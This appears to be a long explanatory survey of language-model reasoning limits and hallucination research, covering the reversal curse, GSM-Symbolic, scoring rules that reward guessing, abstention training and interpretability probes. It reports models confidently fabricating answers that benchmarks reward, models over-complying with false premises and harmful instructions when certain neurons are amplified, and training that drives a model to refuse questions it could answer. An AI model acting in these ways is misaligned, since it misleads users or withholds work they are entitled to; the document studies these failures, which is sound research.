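Tokens make it even harder to count the letters in a word. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the network receives two vocabulary ID numbers, without the spelling. To count the r's, it must recall how each token is spelled, which it must have learned from other text, and keep a tally.

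o1-preview could form acronyms from the second letters of words, which requires knowing how the words are spelled, so reading letters was no longer much of an obstacle for it. Models can still lose count over a long stretch in 2026, as Qwen3.5 did when it tried to copy a repeated character.

### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", whereas a person who learns that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can also name Canada's capital.

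The experiment used invented celebrities, so the model could not have learned about them in pretraining. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the training text always gave the name first for some of them, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." For the others, it always gave the description first. When a prompt gave a description that had always followed the name, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

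This would be expected if the network learned only what training rewarded. To predict the sentence about Daphne Barrington, it must produce the film after the name, but never the name after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

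Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely and a rare fact may never appear in the other order. They propose training on every text twice, once forward and once in reverse, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks.

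The reversal curse is therefore a weakness of ordinary next-token training, not of neural networks in general. It should matter more for obscure facts than for famous ones, which appear on the web in both orders. A model that can search the web can often avoid it by looking up the description.

### Word problems with changed details

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates in which names and numbers can vary, and generated 50 versions of each. They also wrote harder versions with one or two more clauses that affect the answer, and versions with an added clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested.

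| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The results with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score did not change. O1-preview's drop could be due to chance, because a score of 96 on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points. In a later version of the paper, the team acknowledges that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions its critics prefer.

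Still, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The originals may have leaked into the training data. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most of the models would have scored higher on them.

The extra relevant clauses made the questions much harder for small models but had no visible effect on o1-preview. Training on one level of difficulty did not help Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, with the next. After fine-tuning on questions with one extra clause, it did slightly better on those questions but worse on questions with two.

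The best evidence that models learn shortcuts is that irrelevant clauses can change their answers. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. School problems rarely include a number that the solution does not need, so using every number is a shortcut that usually works. Most of the models tested did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same question, all without the irrelevant clause.

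Some of the questions are poorly worded, however. One asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is a reasonable reading because the question makes the donation a condition. By contrast, o1-preview made a clear mistake on a question in which Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, which were 10% lower last year. He owes $291, but o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90. How much of o1-preview's 15-point drop reflects bad reasoning depends on how many questions are as ambiguous as the one about the loaves.

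By late 2024, changed numbers and longer questions no longer caused the best models much trouble, but irrelevant clauses still did. The comparison stops at o1-preview, so it doesn't show whether this holds for the much stronger reasoning models that followed.

### Knowing the parts but failing to combine them

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a gap between explaining a concept and using it. It reports that models often correctly answer keystone questions, which people can normally answer only if they understand the concept, without having that understanding. For example, a teacher would expect a student who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables to be able to write one, but a model might give the same explanation and then write a first line of six syllables.

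The paper concludes that researchers should re-examine widely trusted benchmarks, because tests designed to sample human understanding may not sample a model's understanding well. However, a model can also fail to apply a concept because of a simple error in execution. The model that wrote the faulty haiku, for example, might have known the rule but miscounted the syllables. The paper dates from June 2025, so its findings concern models that are now well behind the best.

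*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates missing knowledge from the failure to use it. A model that gets wrong whether the telephone or powered flight came first may not have learned the dates (1876 and 1903), or it may have learned both and failed to compare them. The benchmark has 390 questions about the order of historical events. The team counted a wrong answer as a failure to combine facts only if the model passed two checks. It had to answer several rewordings of a question about each fact correctly, and it had to answer each part of the main question correctly when asked separately.

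Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored between 88% and 90% on the individual facts. They differed widely on questions that combined only two facts, even when they had passed the knowledge checks. Qwen3-8B, which Yu and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, got none of 17 wrong. DeepHermes-3, trained to imitate written reasoning, got nine of 19 wrong, or 47%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on human preferences, got three of 25 wrong.

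The 47-point gap is based on very few questions, and the two models also differ in their base models and training data. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways with the same questions and training budget. The table gives the share of questions that each version got wrong despite passing the checks.

| Further training | Two facts | Four facts |
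|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 70% |
| Imitating the right answers | 19% | 64% |
| Imitating reasoning and answers | 24% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4% | 25% |

Training the model to imitate reasoning made it slightly worse, while reinforcement learning greatly reduced the failures. This is better evidence that the training method matters than the 47-point gap is. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, whereas imitation teaches it to produce text like the solution it was shown, whether or not those steps would lead it to the right answer on a new question.

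Even so, reinforcement learning did not teach a procedure that worked at every size. After more intensive training on questions with up to six facts, the model still got 72% of eight-fact questions wrong. Including eight-fact questions in the training lowered the error rate to 36%. As with GPT-3 and multiplication, the model improved mostly on the sizes it had practiced.

The prompt in these tests allowed at most four sentences of reasoning, and Qwen3's longer thinking mode was off. Under these conditions, Qwen3's failure rate rose from 57% on questions with four facts to 92% on questions with eight. Turning thinking mode on reduced the failure rates on questions with four, six and eight facts to between 19% and 29%, so most of the failures came from answering with too little reasoning.

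Some of the remaining failures may come from faulty questions. Thinking almost eliminated errors in ordering events, but Qwen3 still got 53% of questions wrong when asked which events came after a given one. The published example of this type asks which of four events followed the signing of Magna Carta, and at least two did: the Black Death and the invention of the printing press. The published example of another type also has two right answers, though it should have only one. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the main tests and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting.

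These results are for small open models in 2026. A frontier model that reasons at length would probably do much better on two or four well-known dates, but the same experiment can still show whether a larger model's wrong answers come from missing facts or from a failure to combine them.

### Shortcuts as parts of procedures

Procedures and shortcuts are less separate than many of these papers suggest. A person who adds long numbers by hand follows a general procedure, but each step relies on a memorized fact such as 6 + 9 = 15. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly reuses memorized facts in different contexts. The feature that combines the 6 and the 9 in 36 + 59 also became active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references.

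In one example, Claude had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The prompt didn't ask for a sum, but the network used its entry for 6 + 9 to get the final 5. When the Anthropic researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The entry is memorized, but the network can use it wherever it needs to add a 6 and a 9, including in text that isn't about arithmetic.

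The network can also hold a result for later use. Given (4 + 5) × 3, Claude computed 9 internally, and other features that detected the remaining multiplication led it to answer 27. A single network can therefore contain memorized facts, rough estimates and sequences of steps, and the mixture can vary between questions.

People also do worse when a familiar task is changed. Most can recite the alphabet but stumble when they try it backward, even though they know the letters. When Liu and colleagues rewrote exam questions, people's scores fell, though much less than the models'. A drop in accuracy after rewording therefore doesn't by itself show that a model cannot reason. The size of the drop matters, and so does a comparison with people on the same questions, which most of these studies don't include.

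Models have solved open problems in mathematics, which is hard to explain as matching whole solutions because the training data contained none. A new proof can consist largely of familiar steps rearranged, so models could still be matching individual steps. But these proofs show that models can combine such steps into long sequences that pass an exact check. Reasoning models have also narrowed or closed several of the gaps described here, and a retest of 50 published findings, discussed later, covers many more.

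Anyone who relies on a model for exact work still needs to know how it will do on unusual inputs. The model's own account of its method is a poor guide, as Claude's claim that it carried the 1 shows. A better test is to take a problem with a known answer, change the numbers to unlikely ones, add an irrelevant detail, and make the problem somewhat larger than usual. A model that has learned a general procedure should handle all three changes, apart from occasional slips.

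## Why does training produce confident false statements?

A model that has learned long multiplication can calculate a product it has never seen, but it cannot calculate a stranger's birthday, so it must guess the date if it hasn't read it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

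They argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward it for continuing to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal *Nature* and adds an experiment.

### Judging text and generating it

A model that generated only valid text could also recognize valid text, since it would give every error a probability of zero. It follows that a model that cannot tell valid text from errors must sometimes generate errors. To measure how often, Kalai and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no test. Half of the items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It accepts an item as valid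 if it gives the item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. For every base model,

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that a text the model generates is an error |
| err_class | The share of test items that the model classifies wrongly |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | The number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors |
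| δ | The gap between two shares: how much of the model's own output lies above the threshold, and how much of the training text does |

If a model misclassifies 10% of the items, there is one valid text for every 100 erroneous ones, and δ is 2%, then at least 17% of what the model generates is wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with the model's output. Each error that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If rejected valid texts make up 5% of the test, they make up 10% of the training text, because half of the test is training text. With a small δ, about 10% of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Valid texts can make up only a little of that 10%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

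δ is a weak measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would lower its loss, and pretraining makes this kind of adjustment. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be close to 1 and it would be useless at predicting text.

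The bound covers any cause of misclassification, including a model unsuited to the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model has only "out of" as input, so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "she" and "he" are equally common in such sentences, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

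### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays, by contrast, are difficult because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting errors from the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the text gives birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two other people once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. This is also roughly the chance that the next birthday to come up is missing from the text, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

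The model may reproduce both one-off birthdays correctly. Its errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared in its training data, and the share of one-off birthdays only estimates how often questions will be about such people. If questions cover people in the same proportions as the training examples, a base model should give wrong answers about 20% of the time, with almost no errors about Einstein and many about obscure people.

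The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5%. With a billion examples the third term is also about 0.5%, and a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 19%, minus δ. With a million examples the third term is nearly 12%, and the guaranteed error rate falls below 8%.

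The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) contains the proof. The training text holds no information about an unseen birthday, so one can imagine drawing the date at random after training. No matter how the model has classified the 365 possible dates, it will on average be wrong on half of the test items about that person. The first bound doubles this half, which gives an error rate equal to the share of unseen facts.

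The bound is also nearly as high as it could be. A simple calibrated model could memorize every birthday in its training data and output a random date for everyone else. With a 20% singleton rate, it would be wrong about 19.9% of the time, because a random date is right one time in 365.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. The theorem already allows for such replies, and a calibrated model gives them only as often as they appear in the text. The theorem's setting is also easier than real life because it assumes that the text contains no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, and the questions resemble the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates without these assumptions. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Where facts follow a pattern, a model can infer some that it never read.

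The result extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). They considered a model that writes without a prompt and never declines to answer. Their typical fact was a post about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of such posts are singletons, meaning that they appear only once in the training text, about half of those that a calibrated model writes will be false. *Innovation* (2026) adds that if any facts are missing from the training text, a calibrated model must produce statements that are not in it, and some of these will probably be false. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

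The singleton rate does not explain invented references, which have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Books and articles usually appear many times on the web, in catalogs, résumés and reference lists, so there should be little statistical reason for models to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. If so, a larger network or a database lookup could prevent these errors, although neither could supply a birthday that nobody has published.

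### Falsehoods that training teaches

Real training text also contains false claims, and a model can learn them like any others. A popular misconception may appear thousands of times, so it does not count toward the singleton rate, and the repetition can make the model highly confident in it. Telling the model to answer only when it is sure will not help with these errors, though post-training reduces some of them, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

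Post-training can also introduce errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on facts that were new to the models. Hallucinations first became less common, then more so as training continued. Neither the classification bound, which concerns base models, nor an explanation based on test scores predicts this, so at least some false statements need a separate explanation.

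### Does every possible model hallucinate?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the one correct answer to a question. It proves that every computable model must hallucinate in at least one imaginable world, whatever its network design, training method or amount of training data.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number all the models and all the possible questions. Let the correct answer to question 1 be anything except model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 be anything except model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is now wrong about at least one question. To make each model wrong infinitely often, let the correct answer to question *n* differ from the answers of models 1 to *n*. Model 5 then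 fails on question 5 and every question after it.

The argument defines the correct answers based on what the models say. It proves that for every model there is some conceivable set of truths that the model gets wrong. It does not show that the truths of our world are such a set, or how often a model will be wrong on questions that people ask. Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. For example, a model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar objection, and adds that computers are very useful even though they cannot compute most mathematical functions.

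The definition also allows only one correct output for each question, so a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would count as hallucinating even if it never made a false claim. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves a similar theorem and explicitly treats silence or refusal as failure. One of its examples is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate.

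Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates in the ordinary sense. It answers questions from a database of known answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have limited use, but it shows that false statements are avoidable. The theorem of Xu and colleagues shows only that no model can know everything, which is a much weaker conclusion than their title suggests.

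### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

If a model can always abstain, post-training should be able to teach it to do so. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can never score below an abstention on these tests, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

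Two OpenAI models from 2025 show what accuracy can hide. Both answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The o4-mini model has higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors as the other model. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking.

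Benchmark scores influence which models and methods developers choose, but reinforcement learning changes a network's weights, often using the same kind of grading. *TruthRL* (2025) shows the effect of this grading. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, a false answer and an abstention received the same negative reward, so training did not favor abstaining over answering falsely. The model soon stopped abstaining almost entirely. When abstaining received a reward of zero and a false answer received −1, the model continued to abstain on some questions.

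### A price for being wrong

To make abstention worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper has a misprint here and gives 2.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

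| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

The American SAT penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks, and to state them in each question, instead of creating more specialized hallucination tests. Stating the penalty matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how much weight an elevator can carry.

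In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues used four models on SimpleQA to test which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With this safeguard, the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table shows average scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
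|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score under the penalty. The penalty favored caution even when the question did not mention it, with the safeguard raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the question also helped on its own, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the safeguard.

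Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped slightly when the question stated that there was no penalty, but they used a different method in that case, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The experiment shows that a penalty would make a cautious model look better, but it cannot show whether companies would train their models differently as a result. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful when a question states a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation.

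### Can models learn from penalties?

Warnings in the prompt have had mixed effects. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) warned frontier models of severe penalties, yet they typically abstained less than 1% of the time while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. But in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

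Building the incentive into training can work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, for abstaining cut its wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. However, the model abstained on 41% of questions, and its accuracy fell. The same training failed on open-ended questions because the model hardly ever said "I don't know" to begin with, so there was almost nothing to reward.

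Teaching one model to follow any stated threshold has been harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added Kalai and colleagues' proposed instruction to the training prompts, with a random threshold each time, but the model refused and hallucinated at nearly the same rates whatever the threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why a larger penalty for wrong answers can fail to change training. The usual algorithm, GRPO, takes the rewards for a group of sampled replies, subtracts their average from each and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight replies are wrong and four are abstentions. Whether the penalty is 1 or 9, the abstentions end up at +1 and the wrong answers at −1, because the division cancels the difference. The penalty's size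 affects the results only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

The same division can also change the confidence threshold the model learns. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, consider a model that abstains so often that a group contains at most one answer. In a group of eight, that answer counts for +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the designers set the penalty so that it should answer only when it is more than 82% sure.

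Che and colleagues also show how a penalty for wrong answers can lead a model to refuse everything. If most of the training questions are too hard, answering loses points on average, so the model becomes less willing to answer even questions it could get right. Once it almost never answers, it has few successes to learn from, and the term that normally keeps a model close to its starting point becomes too weak to pull it back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative values toward zero, so the model appears to be improving. In their test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar problem early in training, when most groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always looks better than answering.

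The two teams propose different remedies. Che and colleagues would train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and apply the threshold only when people use the model. He and colleagues keep abstention as a choice but stop dividing by the standard deviation. Very large penalties would then dominate training, so the team gradually scales down the rewards for high thresholds. This scaling does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

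With this method, a single Qwen3-4B model learned to follow the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the remaining answers from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still below the 90% required by the 0.9 threshold.

The weakest results were on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below the requested level, averaged over ten thresholds. For a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, the shortfall was 37 percentage points with both ordinary right-or-wrong training and the new method. The new method improved the penalized score because the model abstained more often, but its remaining answers were about as unreliable as before. A penalty can make a model more reluctant to guess, but it can't help the model choose which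 questions to answer unless the model has some way to tell a remembered fact from a guess.

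## Can a model tell when it does not know?

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal that separates recall from guessing. They asked the models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and they left out the cases in between.

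They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity at each token down into a few features from a very large set. Each feature received a score,

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown names on which the feature was active. A score of 1 marks a feature that responds to every known name and to no unknown one, and a score of −1 marks the reverse. Some features were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four types of name. One responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

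These scores show only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, the team put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and strengthened one feature at a time. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, while strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly rarer. Refusals fell much further when the team changed the weights so that no part of the network could activate the unknown-name feature. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but invented an answer once the team strengthened the known-name feature enough.

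The features therefore influence whether the model refuses, but the team had to add about twice as much activity as the network normally has at that point. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoder had learned its features from the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Pretraining thus seems to teach a network to recognize names, and post-training uses that ability.

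### How a fabricated answer gets past the refusal

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the Anthropic paper that traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also describes a related mechanism in that model. Researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, though it had no reason to know the name. When the prompt was plain text to continue, with no user or assistant, the model wrote "Pickleball". In a conversation, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a person.

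A group of "can't answer" features produces the apology. They seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress these features, and the model answers "Basketball".

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. His name had activated several of the known-name and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's had. These features responded to the familiar name whether or not the model could recall a title to go with it, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. The model therefore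 gave an answer, and a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible guess.

Interventions on the model's features also gave causal evidence for this account. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-name and known-answer features, the model declined the question about Karpathy. When they activated such features for Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But these interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

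If recognizing a name is enough to make a model answer, even when it hasn't learned the fact requested, fabrication should be most common for moderately well-known people and topics. The model would have learned enough about famous ones to answer correctly, and it would decline to answer about obscure ones. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, which would fit this pattern if the network recognized his name, but nobody has traced the cause of those errors.

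### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons, rather than features, that predict wrong answers. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six open models and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer itself. They then trained a classifier to predict which answers were wrong from as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in 1,000. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier classified 84% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 65% for one using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

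Most of these classifiers also worked on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Gemma's classifier was right 96% of the time, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was right 43% of the time, below the 51% achieved with random neurons.

All of this is correlational, but Gao and colleagues also ran a causal experiment, multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as the idea that cats have feathers, and to rely on false claims in the prompt. They also more often abandoned a right answer when the user objected, and more often followed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that makes the answer untrue. Accepting a false premise is similar to hallucination,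 but the experiment did not test whether the neurons cause ordinary factual errors.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, which repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with weaker results. The neurons again predicted wrong answers, very well on biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance on a set of real web queries. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Accuracy might be expected to rise if the neurons caused hallucinations, but the scoring treated refusals as wrong, so some of the drop may reflect more abstention. Switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy, to 48.2%.

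The chosen neurons were not special either. Of the 22 found in Gemma, 19 closely tracked others that the classifier had left out, and repeating the search on resampled data gave a partly different set. No neuron appeared in the results for all three sets of questions. A small group of neurons can therefore signal likely errors, but these experiments give little reason to expect that removing those neurons would prevent the errors.

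### Measuring the spread of answers

Few users can inspect a leading model's neurons, because its maker keeps the weights private. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can work from the model's answers alone, because a guess tends to change from one attempt to the next.

The first step is to ask the same question several times, with sampling switched on. Next, a language model sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" form one group. The last step is to measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. If $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

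$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c).$$

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and highest when no two do. With five answers, the maximum is ln 5, or about 1.61. Suppose that a model gives these answers to three questions:

| Try | Capital of France | Birthday of an obscure person | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | March 3 | Sydney |
| 2 | It's Paris | June 15 | It's Sydney |
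| 3 | France's capital is Paris | The 3rd of March | The capital is Sydney |
| 4 | The capital is Paris | January 1 | Sydney, Australia |
| 5 | Paris, France | October 9 | Australia's capital is Sydney |
| Group sizes | 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The birthday answers fall into four groups by meaning, so their entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.33, a clear sign of guessing. The grouping matters because the five answers about France are all worded differently. Their entropy would be 1.61 if it were calculated from the exact text, which is higher than the entropy of the birthday answers, even though the model is certain of the answer about France.

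The third column shows that the method misses errors the model repeats consistently. Australia's capital is Canberra, but the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so its score is as low as for Paris. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A misconception learned from the training text is wrong but not arbitrary. A guess can also be consistent if one candidate is much more probable than the rest. If Claude 3.5 Haiku named the same famous paper each time someone asked about Karpathy, semantic entropy would miss that fabrication too.

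The team tested the method on questions in trivia, biology, general knowledge and simple mathematics, sampling ten answers per question. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy averaged 79%, and the entropy of the exact text averaged 69%. Asking a model how likely its answer was to be true scored 70%. The models tested, which included Llama 2, are now several generations old, so these figures do not apply to current models.

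Semantic entropy ranks answers by how doubtful they are, without giving the probability that any of them is right. A model can be well calibrated without providing such a ranking. If it gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust.

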